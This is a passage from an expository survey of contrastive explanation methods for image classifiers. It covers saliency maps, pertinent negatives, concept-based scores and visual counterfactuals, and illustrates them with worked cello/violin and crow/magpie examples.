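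The setting also affects which class a region appears to favour. At 0.6, the cello example gives 1.2 for the strings, 1.7 for the lower body, 0.1 for the neck and 0.6 for the spike. The strings reappear, and the neck becomes weak evidence for "cello" although it favours "violin". Wang and Wang's harmless change of weights would also alter the map, since adding 1 to the spike's weight for every class would raise the spike from 0.6 to 1. Such changes cancel only at strength 1, so a viewer needs that setting to see what favours one class over the other, and should read a map at 0.6 as partly pointwise.

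Finer-CAM needs no photograph of the alternative class because it uses the classifier's weights for that class. It also works with CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The user types the class names, and each logit measures how well the text fits the image. This removes one obstacle from the previous section, since anyone can get a logit for "jackdaw" by typing it. But the resulting map explains CLIP, not another classifier that lacks the class.

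The order of operations also matters. If someone makes Grad-CAM maps for "cello" and "violin", sets negative values to zero, and then subtracts one map from the other, the result loses the spike's evidence against "violin", because the spike is 0 on both maps. Finer-CAM avoids this by combining the logits first. CWOX subtracts one map from another, so it would lose the spike if its starting maps had no negative values.

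An older method loses this information for a related reason. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) wanted to locate named objects in crowded pictures. Their method assigns a probability of 1 to an output and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to their activity multiplied by the connecting weight, and passes nothing along negative weights. For "cello", the strings get 3/6, the lower body 2/6 and the neck 1/6.

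To make the maps more specific, the method constructs an imaginary "non-cello" output by reversing the sign of every cello weight, then subtracts that output's map from the cello map. The contrast is therefore with the negation of the class rather than with another class. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the plain map for "elephant" also covered the zebra, and the subtraction largely removed the zebra from the map. In the cello example the subtraction changes nothing, because no cello weight is negative and so the "non-cello" output has nothing to pass down. In a deep network, some units feed both outputs indirectly, and the subtraction can cancel what the two maps share.

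The rule also allows a contrast with a named class, since one backward pass can handle any weighted combination of outputs. Starting with +1 on "cello" and −1 on "violin" gives −0.10 for the strings, +0.23 for the lower body, −0.13 for the neck and 0 for the spike. The spike gets 0 because the method skips negative weights. The strings now favour "violin", even though they add exactly 3 to each logit, because they make up three fifths of the positive evidence for "violin" and only half of that for "cello".

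This matters little for locating objects, and Zhang and colleagues found a clear gain from subtracting the map for the negated class. On difficult photographs with several kinds of object, the brightest point landed on the right object in 72.3% of cases, against 60.4% without the subtraction. But when they drew a box around the bright area and compared it with the whole object, on a different set of images, the subtraction raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0%, because it had shrunk the map to the object's most distinctive part. That is a drawback for finding outlines, but it is more or less what one would want from an explanation of why an image was assigned to one class rather than another.

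### Losses, products and projections

Other methods combine the two classes in less obvious ways. The table shows the results of several of them for the contrast between "cello" and "violin". Heatmaps usually show relative brightness, so each row is scaled to give the lower body the value 1. Negative values favour "violin".

| Construction | Strings | Lower body | Neck | Floor spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
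| Cello logit alone (pointwise) | 1.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cello logit minus violin logit | 0 | 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Same, with strength 0.6 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Gradient of the cello probability | 0.15 | 1 | −0.28 | 0.56 |
| Loss with "violin" as the label | −0.02 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| Product of logit maps | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Product of probability maps | 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Projection | 0.16 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.60 |

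Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, borrow a tool from training. A network learns by computing a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the correct label, and working backwards to see what would reduce it. Their method computes the loss as though the alternative class were the correct label and passes its gradient to Grad-CAM. For "violin" the usual loss is −log p(violin), and the derivation above gives its gradient directly:

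grad loss = sum over the other classes c of p(c) × (grad z(c) − grad z(violin))

With "cello" at 0.867, the sum is almost entirely the contrast between cello and violin. However, the predicted class dominates the sum only because its probability is high. If "cello" were at 0.40 and "banjo" at 0.35, the map would roughly show what favours cello or banjo over violin.

The alternative class can also be the predicted class itself. The loss then measures how far the classifier is from complete certainty, and the map shows which parts of the image lower that certainty. In the cello example, only the neck would be positive. When Prabhushankar and colleagues did this with a photograph of a bull mastiff and a cat, the map highlighted the cat.

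They computed maps for all 999 alternatives to the same photograph's class. Most were similar and marked the dog's face, including those for "golf ball" and "minibus". When the alternative was "boxer", a similar breed, the map shifted to the snout. The cello example suggests why most of the maps were alike. If strings, bodies, necks and spikes are all irrelevant to a class, its weights for them are near zero, so subtracting those weights from the cello weights leaves the pointwise map nearly unchanged.

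Wang and Vasconcelos's method, SCOUT, multiplies the heatmap for the predicted class by the complement of the heatmap for the alternative class. A region's complement is the highest value on the alternative's heatmap minus the region's own value there. The multiplication is meant to keep regions that count for the predicted class and count little for the alternative.

The rule goes wrong in two places when applied to logits. The violin map peaks at 3, so the complements are 0 for the strings, 2.5 for the lower body, 1.5 for the neck and 4 for the spike. Multiplying them by the cello values of 3, 2, 1 and 0 gives 0, 5, 1.5 and 0. The spike drops off the map despite having the largest complement, because it contributes nothing to the cello logit. The neck stays on the map although it favours "violin", because its violin value is below the peak. The product selects regions that support "cello"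 and are not the best evidence for "violin", which are not necessarily the regions that favour "cello" over "violin".

SCOUT as published explains probabilities, which are already contrasts. With probability maps, the neck drops to zero and the spike takes second place, as it should. In this example, the correct result comes from the softmax, not the multiplication, so using the same rule with logit maps would lose it. SCOUT also has a third factor, a map of the regions that make the classifier confident, meant to sharpen the result when the two classes are similar. One of the confidence scores that Wang and Vasconcelos tried is the highest class probability. In the cello photograph, that is the cello probability, so the third factor repeats the first if both maps come from the same layer.

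*CASE* uses projection to remove what the classes share. The gradient of each logit can be drawn as an arrow with one coordinate per feature, say (3, 2, 1, 0) for "cello" and (3, 0.5, 1.5, −1) for "violin". The method removes the part of the cello arrow that points along the violin arrow. It multiplies matching coordinates, adds the products to get 11.5, and divides by the squared length of the violin arrow, 12.5, which gives 0.92. Subtracting 0.92 times the violin arrow from the cello arrow leaves (0.24, 1.54, −0.38, 0.92). With one alternative class, projection is therefore subtraction of that class's gradient, scaled by a factor calculated from the two gradients. The published method uses the average gradient of three often-confused classes instead of the gradient of a single alternative.

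The strings keep a small positive value here, and they also keep one (0.54) in the opposite contrast, "violin" rather than "cello". If these values were shares of a margin, the strings would favour each class over the other, which is impossible. The result also depends on the arbitrary part of the weights. Raising every class's weight for the spike by 1 changes no probability, but the strength becomes exactly 1 and the strings vanish from the map. These effects are small in the example, but they mean that a faint region on such a map may have no bearing on the choice between the two classes.

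When two gradients are almost parallel, projection leaves very little of the original. *CASE* reports checking 4,774 maps and finding that the remainder was always at least a ten-thousandth as long as the original gradient. None of those maps was empty, but some could still have been weak. Scaling a heatmap's values to the full range of colours makes a small remainder look as strong as a large one, so it helps to print the size of the margin beside the map.

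### Finding the contrast by changing the image

*Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) alters the photograph and measures how the classifier's response changes, instead of combining gradients. It searches for a small change to the pixels that lowers the square of the predicted class's logit and raises the square of the alternative's, with a penalty for disturbing the other logits. It then compares two maps for the alternative class, one from the original photograph and one from the altered version. Regions whose support for the alternative has grown form a "negative" map, and regions whose support has shrunk form a "positive" one. The method uses the altered photograph only to compute the two heatmaps that viewers see.

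In the cello example, the steepest first step of this search reduces the lower body, strings and spike in the proportions 20 to 12 to 8 and leaves the neck unchanged. The strings are reduced because squaring the logits gives the larger one more influence. An objective based on the plain margin would have left them unchanged too. With the violin weights held fixed, the strings lose the most support for "violin", so they are strongest on the "positive" map, even though they do nothing to separate the classes. The weakened spike appears on the "negative" map because it now counts less against "violin". These figures are only a rough guide, since the real method takes many steps, starts from several random points and uses gradients of probabilities.

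They do fit one of the paper's examples. For "why flamingo, rather than spoonbill?", the negative map highlights the head, where Wang and colleagues say the birds differ most. The positive map highlights the body, which they describe as a similarity, so it does not show what favours "flamingo" over "spoonbill". In another example, which contrasts an impala with a hartebeest, they say the negative map shows suppressed features and the positive map shows promoted ones. This reverses their own definitions for this kind of question. Since the inventors' own readings vary, other viewers are unlikely to interpret the two colours correctly without an explicit key.

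### When both classes use the same region

So far, each feature of the cello has had its own region of the image. In a photograph, many features share a region, and a heatmap adds their contributions together. Suppose that the strings consist of two features, thickness and spacing. Thickness adds 2 to the cello logit and 0.5 to the violin logit, while spacing adds 1 to the cello logit and 2.5 to the violin logit. The strings still add 3 to each logit in total. But thickness favours "cello" by 1.5 and spacing favours "violin" by 1.5, so the two cancel to zero on the map. The region looks irrelevant to the choice between the instruments, although the classifier uses it heavily as evidence for both.

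Every method above that builds on Grad-CAM has this problem, because Grad-CAM adds up its feature maps at each position to make the heatmap. Showing the feature maps one at a time would avoid the cancellation, but the viewer would then have to work out what each one responds to.

More often the contributions do not cancel, and the heatmap highlights the region without showing what about it matters. The Laysan albatross has a white throat and a yellow bill, while the sooty albatross has a black throat and a black bill. SCOUT correctly marks the Laysan's throat and bill, but the map would look the same if the classifier relied on the shape of the bill or the texture of the feathers. Wang and Vasconcelos therefore add a photograph of the alternative class and mark the corresponding region there, with the roles of the classes reversed. Viewers can then compare a white throat with a black one,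 but they still have to decide which visible differences the classifier used, and the two photographs also differ in pose and lighting.

Prabhushankar and colleagues introduce their method with an example that has the same gap. To show why a bird is a spoonbill rather than a flamingo, their method highlights the spoonbill's neck, and they explain that flamingos have a longer, S-shaped one. The heatmap only marks the neck, and the difference in length and shape comes from people who already know both birds.

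Finer-CAM's version for text offers a partial check. A user can make one map for the contrast between two species and another for the contrast between a named trait, such as red shoulder patches, and the word "bird". If the two maps agree, Zhang and colleagues infer that the classifier has recognised the trait. Agreement does show that the classifier used the part of the bird where the trait is, but a classifier that responded to the shape of the shoulder and ignored its colour could produce the same match.

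## Missing features and contrasts stated in concepts

A heatmap can only mark what is in the photograph, so it can't show the missing white shoulder patch that would change "crow" to "magpie". Some methods address this by naming what the image lacks. A heatmap also doesn't show which property of a highlighted throat or bill affected the classification. Other methods address this by stating the contrast in concepts, which are features inside the classifier that a person can recognise.

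### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

Doctors often cite missing symptoms when they explain a diagnosis. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no chills or sputum. The symptoms that are present fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of chills and sputum suggests flu. In medicine and criminology, the features that are present are called pertinent positives, and the missing ones are called pertinent negatives. Dhurandhar and colleagues built the contrastive explanations method (CEM) to find both for a neural network. In an image, a pertinent positive is a small part that is enough to get the same prediction, and a pertinent negative is a small addition that would change the prediction.

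The image example uses MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits with light strokes on a black background. The network classifies 99.4% of the test digits correctly. For one "3", the pertinent positive is a set of lit pixels that still looks like a 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, and adding it changes the network's output to "5". In another case, a horizontal line turns a "4" into a "9".

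A pertinent negative is a feature whose absence from the picture supports the prediction, like the missing line at the top of the "3". A region that a heatmap marks as negative is in the picture and counts against the prediction, as the neck of the cello counts against "cello". Dhurandhar and colleagues leave out features that are present and count against the class because they think someone who asks "why this class?" mainly wants the evidence for it.

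To find a pertinent negative, CEM searches for an addition δ, which holds one number per pixel and can only brighten the image. It looks for the δ that minimises

c × max(m, −κ) + β × (sum of |δ|) + (sum of δ²) + γ × (reconstruction error)

Here m is the margin after the addition, measured against the other class with the highest score. The first term falls as that class catches up, and stops falling once it leads by κ. The second term pushes most entries of δ to exactly zero, so the addition covers few pixels, and the third discourages large changes. The last term uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress digits and rebuild them. It rebuilds digit-like images well and others badly, so its error penalises additions that don't look like handwriting.

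Suppose that "3" leads "5" by a margin of 3 and leads "8" by slightly more. Lighting 12 pixels at the top would put "5" ahead, and lighting 30 pixels down the left side would put "8" ahead. With β at 0.1, as in the paper, and κ and γ at 0, the objective takes these values:

| Addition | Prediction | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
| 12 pixels at the top | 5 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
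| 30 pixels on the left | 8 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

At the two lower values of c, adding nothing gives the lowest loss, so the search fails. CEM multiplies c by ten after a failed search, and when c is 10, adding the line at the top gives the lowest loss.

CEM contrasts the prediction with whichever class takes the smallest addition to reach, which was "5" in this example. A person who wondered why the digit wasn't an "8" gets no answer. Dhurandhar and colleagues also applied CEM to invoices that a network had rated as low, medium or high risk. One medium-risk invoice could have moved in either direction, and CEM explained only why it wasn't high risk, because that took less change. Measuring m against a class that the user names would remove this limitation, though the addition might then be much larger.

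For pertinent positives, CEM looks for the smallest part of the digit that keeps the predicted class ahead. For one "2", a small piece of the tail was enough without the autoencoder, while the pertinent positive found with it included a thicker tail and more of the vertical curve. Dhurandhar and colleagues find the second version easier to interpret. But the first is closer to the definition, since the extra pixels aren't needed, and it shows that the network classifies a fragment of a tail as a "2", which readers couldn't tell from the fuller version.

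### What counts as missing

Any image lacks countless things, as the example of the Queen and the milk showed. CEM narrows these down by using only pixels and accepting only a small addition that changes the classification to a nearby class. Dhurandhar and colleagues concede that this helps most when the classes are similar. The pertinent negatives between a microwave and an aeroplane would be so numerous that they would probably overwhelm the user.

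A method also needs a baseline, a value that represents absence. For MNIST, the baseline is black. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using the most common pixel value and treating any move away from it as an addition. In a photo of a crow on snow, white is the most common value, so painting a white patch on the crow's shoulder would count as deleting part of the bird, and CEM could not offer the patch as a pertinent negative. If the crow stood in front of black rock, the same patch would count as an addition.

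Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), including several members of the same team, later accepted in *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* that CEM doesn't work for colour images. If adding means brightening, a dark object on a light background can be brightened until it disappears, and this would still count as adding something. They also found that on greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes, CEM usually changed the prediction by altering a few pixels, which left an image that looked almost the same to a person. The prediction for one sneaker changed to "sandal" for no visible reason, and CEM found no acceptable addition for a pair of trousers. The explanation of the sneaker is true of the network, because the altered pixels do change its output, but it doesn't tell a reader anything they could put into words.

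### Adding attributes instead of pixels

CEM-MAF, the method that Luss and colleagues propose, adds recognisable attributes. It needs a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a realistic image. It also needs a set of attribute functions, each of which returns a higher value the more an image shows of one attribute, such as makeup. Adding now means raising some attributes without lowering any others. The search minimises

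γ × (attributes lost) + β × (sum of attribute values) − c × min(lead of the new class, κ) + η × (change in the image)² + ν × (change in the code)²

The first term adds up how far each attribute has dropped below its original value and ignores any rises. The second keeps the number of additions small, and the third plays the same role as the first term in CEM. The last two keep the new image close to the original in both pixels and latent code.

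For faces, Luss and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. The classifier sorts each face into one of eight classes, such as "young, male, not smiling". They trained attribute functions for eleven of the labels, including high cheekbones, bangs and heavy makeup. According to the method, the classifier would have labelled one young man "smiling" if he had had high cheekbones, and two others as women if they had worn makeup. In another case, the label changed from woman to man when the method gave the face a single hair colour and removed the bangs. This removal breaks the rule about only adding attributes, which can happen because the formula penalises removals but doesn't forbid them.

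The skin lesion pictures had no attribute labels, so Luss and colleagues trained a generator in which each number of the latent code tends to control one visible property. They chose ten of these numbers, which correspond to size, roundness, darkness and how well defined the border is. According to the resulting explanations, one melanoma would have been classified as a nevus (a mole) if it had been rounder, and a benign growth would have been classified as a melanoma if it had been darker.

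These lesion features vary by degree and are not simply present or absent. A lesion that isn't round is oval, so the researchers have to decide which direction counts as adding a feature. Their explanations include both "rounder" and "more oval", both "darker" and "lighter", and also "smaller", which is hard to call an addition. Such explanations can still be useful, since "it would be a mole if it were rounder" is a clear contrast. But they place the lesion on a scale, while the term "pertinent negatives" suggests that something is missing from the picture, as makeup can be missing from a face.

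### A sentence about the bird or about the classifier

An explanation can also state a missing feature in words. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a white-necked raven with the explanation "This is not a Bobolink because it does not have a yellow nape." The bobolink is a songbird, and the nape is the back of the neck. When the same species is contrasted with the American crow, the explanation mentions the crow's pointy black beak, since the raven's is thick and blunt.

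The system starts from a photograph, its class and an alternative class. In the experiments, the alternative is the species in the most similar photograph from another class, with similarity computed from a network's internal features. An earlier program has learned to write descriptions such as "this is a red bird with a red beak". The system collects that program's descriptions of the alternative species and extracts the noun phrases. A second program, the evidence checker, scores how well each phrase fits the photograph. The system then negates the lowest-scoring phrase and inserts it into a template. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) selects phrases in the same way.

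Nobody had a list of what each photograph lacks, so Hendricks and colleagues created one to train the checker. They assumed that most attributes exclude each other, so that a bird with a red eye doesn't have a black one, and changed the attributes in people's descriptions of each photograph to get false phrases. They counted an error whenever the chosen phrase appeared in people's descriptions of the same photograph, which would mean that the sentence denied something visible. The error rate was 7.37% with the better of two checkers and 16.26% when they picked a phrase at random. The true rate may be higher, because people don't mention everything they see.

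A sentence can be correct without giving the classifier's reason. Hendricks and colleagues state that their text isn't meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning. Their system uses image features from parts of a bird classifier, but it never compares the logits of the two species or tests how a yellow nape would change them. If the classifier told ravens from bobolinks by the background, the system could still produce the sentence about the nape. The rule for choosing a phrase has a similar weakness, because the lowest score goes to the feature that is most clearly missing, and that feature may have little effect on the margin.

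The sentence is a fact about birds if the checker is right. It is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to learn to recognise bobolinks, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to trust the classifier. Its wording doesn't show whether it describes the birds or the classifier. Hendricks and colleagues considered testing the classifier directly by changing the colour of a wing in the photograph and observing the output, but they judged such editing too difficult for natural images at the time.

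People can also make the reverse mistake of treating a fact about a classifier as a fact about the world. Dhurandhar and colleagues applied CEM to brain scans from 293 people, about half of them diagnosed with autism. In the five people whom the classifier labelled autistic, the pertinent negatives most often involved connections in the default mode network, a set of brain regions. Dhurandhar and colleagues took this to suggest that these regions are under-connected in autism, which agrees with earlier studies. But the classifier was right only about 61% of the time. Its pertinent negatives show which connections would have changed its output, and the claim about autism depends on the earlier studies.

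### Finding concepts inside the classifier

Another group of methods extracts concepts from the classifier's internal activity. CoCoX, by Akula, Wang and Zhu (2020), was one of the first contrastive methods in this group. As Visser and colleagues describe it, CoCoX obtains concepts with K-means, which groups similar items. It then looks for the smallest set of concepts to add or remove to change the prediction. Akula, Wang and Zhu call the resulting explanations fault-lines.

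The explanation depends heavily on whether a method can add concepts or only remove them. If it can add them, the white shoulder patch alone could be a fault-line for the crow. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* only permits erasing concepts. Erasing the black belly removes its contribution of 1.3 and leaves a margin of 0.7, so the prediction is still "crow". Erasing the short tail as well brings the margin to −0.3 and changes the prediction. The explanation is then "black belly and short tail", and it can never include the patch, which isn't in the image to be erased. Both explanations are true of the classifier, but readers need the belly and tail to understand what the prediction rests on, while the patch is more useful for judging how easily the prediction would change.

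Visser and colleagues don't look for a change of prediction at all. Their method, contrastive concept importance, divides the margin among concepts, much as a contrastive saliency map divides it among regions. They split the network near the end and record the activity that reaches the last part for many images or crops of one class. A technique called non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates each record as a sum of ten patterns, which are the concepts, in varying amounts that are never negative. A new image receives its own ten amounts, u(1) to u(10). With M for the margin between the predicted class and the alternative, the importance of concept i is

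importance(i) = u(i) × (integral from a = 0 to 1 of the slope of M with respect to u(i), taken at a × u)

The formula increases all ten amounts together from zero to their values in the image and averages the slope of the margin with respect to concept i along the way. If each logit is just a weighted sum of the concept amounts, this slope is constant, and the importance of concept i is its amount multiplied by the difference between its weights for the two classes.

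This can solve the problem of the cello strings, whose thickness and spacing cancelled out on the heatmap. As separate concepts they would score +1.5 and −1.5, and both would be visible. But this only works if the factorisation separates them. If the thick strings in the sample images are always widely spaced, it may well combine the two into one concept, whose score would again be zero.

Visser and colleagues tested the scores on 202 pairs of ImageNet classes by removing the two highest-ranked concepts and measuring the change in the margin. This shifted the margin in the expected direction more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over ordinary importance scores was clearest for concepts that favour the alternative class, like the beagle concept that favoured the foxhound. The tests support the sign and rank of a score, but the ten concepts only approximate the network's activity,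 and Visser and colleagues advise caution about a score's exact size.

They also checked how specific the concepts are by intervening on the top two for "beagle" rather than "English foxhound". This also shifted the network's preference for dogs over everything else, so the concepts that best separated the two breeds still included much of what makes either breed look like a dog.

Each score also splits into effects on the beagle logit and the foxhound logit. Visser and colleagues use this split to distinguish evidence that both breeds share from evidence for only one. But Wang and Wang's objection to pointwise maps also applies to the split, so the sum of the two parts is a safer basis for conclusions than either part alone.

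A missing feature always contributes zero in the formula, because a concept that doesn't occur in the image has an amount of zero, and that amount is multiplied by the slope. In the experiments, the concepts also come only from images of the predicted class, so a magpie's shoulder patch might not be among the crow's ten concepts.

### Comparing two similar images

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), from the University of Bamberg, presents a method whose explanations mention both present and missing concepts. The paper applies it to a network that distinguishes teapots from vases. Given a photograph of a teapot, the method finds the vase photograph with the most similar internal representation in the network. It treats each of the 512 filters in one layer as a concept and computes how relevant each filter was to the prediction for each photograph.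 It then removes the concepts found in both photographs. The resulting explanation is that the network predicted "teapot" instead of "vase" because the image contains certain concepts and lacks others.

In Miller's terms, this answers a bi-factual question, because the network really did label the two photographs differently. But some of the differences between the photographs may have nothing to do with why the first wasn't labelled "vase". For example, the vase in the second might have a floral pattern that wouldn't change the margin if someone painted it on the teapot.

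To study how long such explanations are, the Bamberg researchers ranked the concepts by relevance and divided them into four bands, each accounting for a quarter of the total relevance. Explanations had a median length of about 17 concepts in the top band and about 40, 78 and 100 in the others. The researchers conclude that highly relevant concepts lead to simpler explanations, but much of the difference in length probably follows from how they made the bands. A few strong concepts can make up a quarter of the relevance, while it takes a great many weak ones to do the same, so the lower bands have more concepts to list. Miller found that people usually cite one or two causes, so even 17 concepts is a lot for a reader.

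The bands also affect what "doesn't contain" means. If the method compares the photographs band by band, as the evaluation suggests, a filter could be in the top band for the vase and just below it for the teapot. The top-band explanation would then list the filter's concept as missing from the teapot, although the network responded to it there too.

The researchers also checked whether explanations keep the same length when the picture changes slightly. Turning the picture upside down changed the length significantly only in the weakest band. Rotating it by 10 degrees did so in at least two of the middle and upper bands; the paper's text and table are inconsistent about the top band. Random noise changed the length in every band, but the paper describes the explanations as shorter in one passage and longer in another. These tests can't show that an explanation is stable, because they only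 count its concepts. An explanation could still have 17 concepts after every one of them had been replaced. The researchers acknowledge this and leave tests of faithfulness and of people's understanding to later work.

### Two programs arguing about one image

*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) presents the contrast as a debate between two programs, called agents. One argues for the predicted class and the other for the runner-up. They take turns contributing one feature of the image at a time. The debate ends when they agree or when new features add little to the earlier ones.

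The agents can interpret the same feature differently. Kori and colleagues illustrate this with two people discussing a pizzeria. One mentions pineapple on the pizza as a reason not to go, but the other likes pineapple and counts it as a reason to go. When an agent receives a feature from its opponent, it checks whether the feature raises or lowers its own confidence in the predicted class, and records it as support or attack accordingly. Readers see evidence in the image for both classes. For the cello, the second agent might offer the neck, which favours "violin". Because every argument is a feature of the image, the agents have no direct way to cite a missing feature.

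The agents work with a fixed stock of typical features for each class, which the system builds during training, rather than with the classifier's own features. A second classifier learns to reproduce the original one's predictions from this stock. Kori and colleagues measure how well it does so by completeness, the share of test images on which the second classifier, given the debate, makes the same prediction as the original. Completeness was at least 0.96 for classifiers trained on correct labels. It was 0.97 for one untrained network with random weights, while the heatmap methods they compared reached at most 0.41.

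The 0.97 isn't a fault, because a good copy should match an untrained network too. But it shows that the measure establishes little about a classifier's reasons, since two classifiers can give the same labels using different features. The debates also often end without a verdict. With correctly labelled training data, the agents agreed on 24% to 57% of the test images, depending on the network and the dataset. Kori and colleagues trained the agents to disagree and don't regard this as a failure. Still, a debate may show the evidence for each class without showing why the classifier assigned one of them.

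### When the name is wrong

A heatmap can only highlight an albatross's bill, whereas the phrase "yellow bill" suggests that the bill's colour mattered. That is accurate if the classifier responds to the colour, but none of these methods gets its words from the classifier. In CEM-MAF they come from labels on faces or from researchers who looked at generated lesions, and in Hendricks and colleagues' system they come from descriptions of birds. Visser and colleagues number their concepts and show sample crops, so viewers have to name the concepts themselves. Naming is optional in the Bamberg method, and Kori and colleagues hope that experts in the field will later attach meanings to the features their agents exchange.

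CEM-MAF's explanation for its first face may name the wrong attribute. According to the method, the man isn't smiling because he lacks high cheekbones, but in the altered picture his mouth is also wider, in what Luss and colleagues describe as a closed-mouth smile. Smiling lifts the cheeks, so a program that learned "high cheekbones" from labelled photographs may partly respond to smiles. The classifier may have reacted to the mouth and ignored the cheekbones. Luss and colleagues point out that their pertinent negatives are certain to change the prediction, but this guarantee applies to the whole altered picture, not to the attribute in the caption. Participants in their user study preferred this kind of explanation, but their preference isn't evidence that the caption is right, since they had no way to check it against the network.

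Concepts taken from inside the classifier avoid this problem, but people still have to name them from examples. Suppose all the sample crops for one concept show long yellow bills, so a researcher calls it "yellow bill". The invented figures below show how active the concept is when the researcher tries other bills.

| Bill | Activity of the concept |
|---|---|
| Long and yellow | 0.9 |
| Long and black | 0.8 |
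| Short and yellow | 0.2 |

The concept responds mainly to bill length. The name seemed right because length and colour always went together in the samples, and more samples of the same kind would only have made the name seem more certain. The score can still be correct, and removing the concept would still change the margin by the expected amount, so a test like that of Visser and colleagues would not reveal the mistake. A reader who trusts the name will expect the classifier to have trouble with an albatross that has a long black bill. The heatmap would have highlighted the same bill without ruling out shape as the cause.

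## Altered images that receive the alternative class

An altered photograph can show a difference without describing it in words. If a method shortens an albatross's bill but leaves it yellow, and the prediction changes, viewers can see that the length changed and the colour didn't. Anyone can run the classifier on such a visual counterfactual to check that it receives the alternative class. Establishing what the alteration explains is harder, because a great many altered images would receive that class and the method has to choose one.

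### A search with three conditions

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the usual definition as a constrained search. For a classifier with many classes, it amounts to this:

minimise the distance between the original and the altered image, provided that (1) the alternative class has the highest logit and (2) the altered image looks like a real one

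The altered image has to stay close to the original. Otherwise, any photograph of a violin would count as a counterfactual for the cello, and viewers couldn't tell which of the many differences mattered. The altered image also has to be realistic, because the search could otherwise return a pattern of pixels that never occurs in photographs.

The cello image from the earlier example has logits of 6 for "cello" and 4 for "violin". The table shows the effect of removing its features.

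| Removed | Cello logit | Violin logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | cello |
| Strings | 3 | 1 | cello |
| Lower body | 4 | 3.5 | cello |
| Neck | 5 | 2.5 | cello |
| Floor spike | 6 | 5 | cello |
| Lower body and floor spike | 4 | 4.5 | violin |

Removing only one part is not enough, and no other pair works. The contrastive saliency map gave the lower body +1.5 and the spike +1, so a reader could have worked out that both must be removed to overcome a margin of 2. The counterfactual shows directly that both are needed, but it doesn't show that the body contributes more than the spike.

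A search can also weaken or strengthen features instead of removing them. Which change is smallest then depends on how one measures its size. In the next table, a margin of 0 means the classes are tied, and the slightest further step changes the classifier's output to "violin".

| Edit | Features changed | Sum of the changes | Straight-line distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower body −0.86, neck +0.29, spike −0.57 | 3 | 1.71 | 1.07 | 0 |
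| Lower body −1, spike −0.5 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Lower body −1, spike −1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 | −0.5 |

The first edit has the smallest straight-line distance from the original image, and the second has the smallest sum of changes. The third is larger on both measures but much easier to describe. All three accurately reflect the classifier's behavior, and the designer's choice of distance measure determines which one people see.

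### Swapping patches with another photograph

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take the new image content from a photograph that the classifier already assigns to the alternative class, rather than inventing it. One of their examples explains why a bird is classified as a crested auklet rather than a red-faced cormorant. It shows a photograph of each bird with a box around the beak, which means that if the auklet's beak looked like the cormorant's, the network would give "cormorant" a higher score.

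The method splits the network at a late layer. The first part turns a photograph into a grid of cells, each holding a list of feature values, and the second part turns the grid into class probabilities. The method replaces cells in the auklet's grid with cells from the cormorant's and looks for the fewest replacements that change the prediction. Trying every combination is impractical because a 7 by 7 grid allows 2,401 single replacements and almost 2.8 million pairs. Goyal and colleagues therefore try every single replacement, keep the one that raises the probability of the alternative class most, and repeat until the prediction changes. This can take more replacements than necessary if two of them only work together.

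A faster version of the search finds each swap by gradient descent. On bird photographs, it chose the same swap as the full search in about 80% of cases. On average, its swaps gave the alternative class 92% of the probability that the best swap gave.

The mixed grid exists only inside the network. The procedure never produces an altered photograph, so viewers have to imagine the result from the two boxes. Goyal and colleagues call their explanations faithful by design because the network itself computes the effect of each swap. This guarantees the effect on the second part of the network, but a real auklet with a cormorant's beak might not get the same prediction, since there may be no photograph that produces the mixed grid. Each cell also contains information from a wider area than its box covers.

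Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, found that the method sometimes replaced one part of a bird with a different part, such as a wing with a head. They added a second score, which estimates how likely it is that two cells show the same part. The method now picks the swap with the highest value of

log(probability of the alternative class) + 0.4 × log(match between the parts)

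These invented figures show the effect for the crow and the magpie:

| Swap | Probability of "magpie" | Match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow's wing for magpie's head | 0.60 | 0.01 | −2.35 |
| Crow's shoulder for magpie's shoulder | 0.40 | 0.50 | −1.19 |

The new rule selects the second swap instead of the first, which the old rule would select. The match comes from a separate network trained on images without class labels. Vandenhende and colleagues first tried the classifier's own features, but these often differ widely for the same body part on different birds.

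They also draw cells from several photographs of the alternative class, since a single one may hide the relevant part or show it from an awkward angle. This multiplies the number of possible swaps, but the match is quick to compute, so the method uses it to discard 90% of them before running the classifier on the rest. According to the paper, the swaps are 27% more consistent in the parts they exchange than those of a competing method, and the search is about ten times faster. Both teams also used their explanations to teach people bird species.

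Vandenhende and colleagues argue that the second network doesn't reduce faithfulness, because it has no influence on the classifier's prediction for the mixed grid. But it does influence which successful swaps people see. If a classifier responds to a magpie's head wherever it appears, even in place of a wing, then people could learn something about the classifier from a swap that looks like nonsense, and the matching rule would tend to hide that swap from them.

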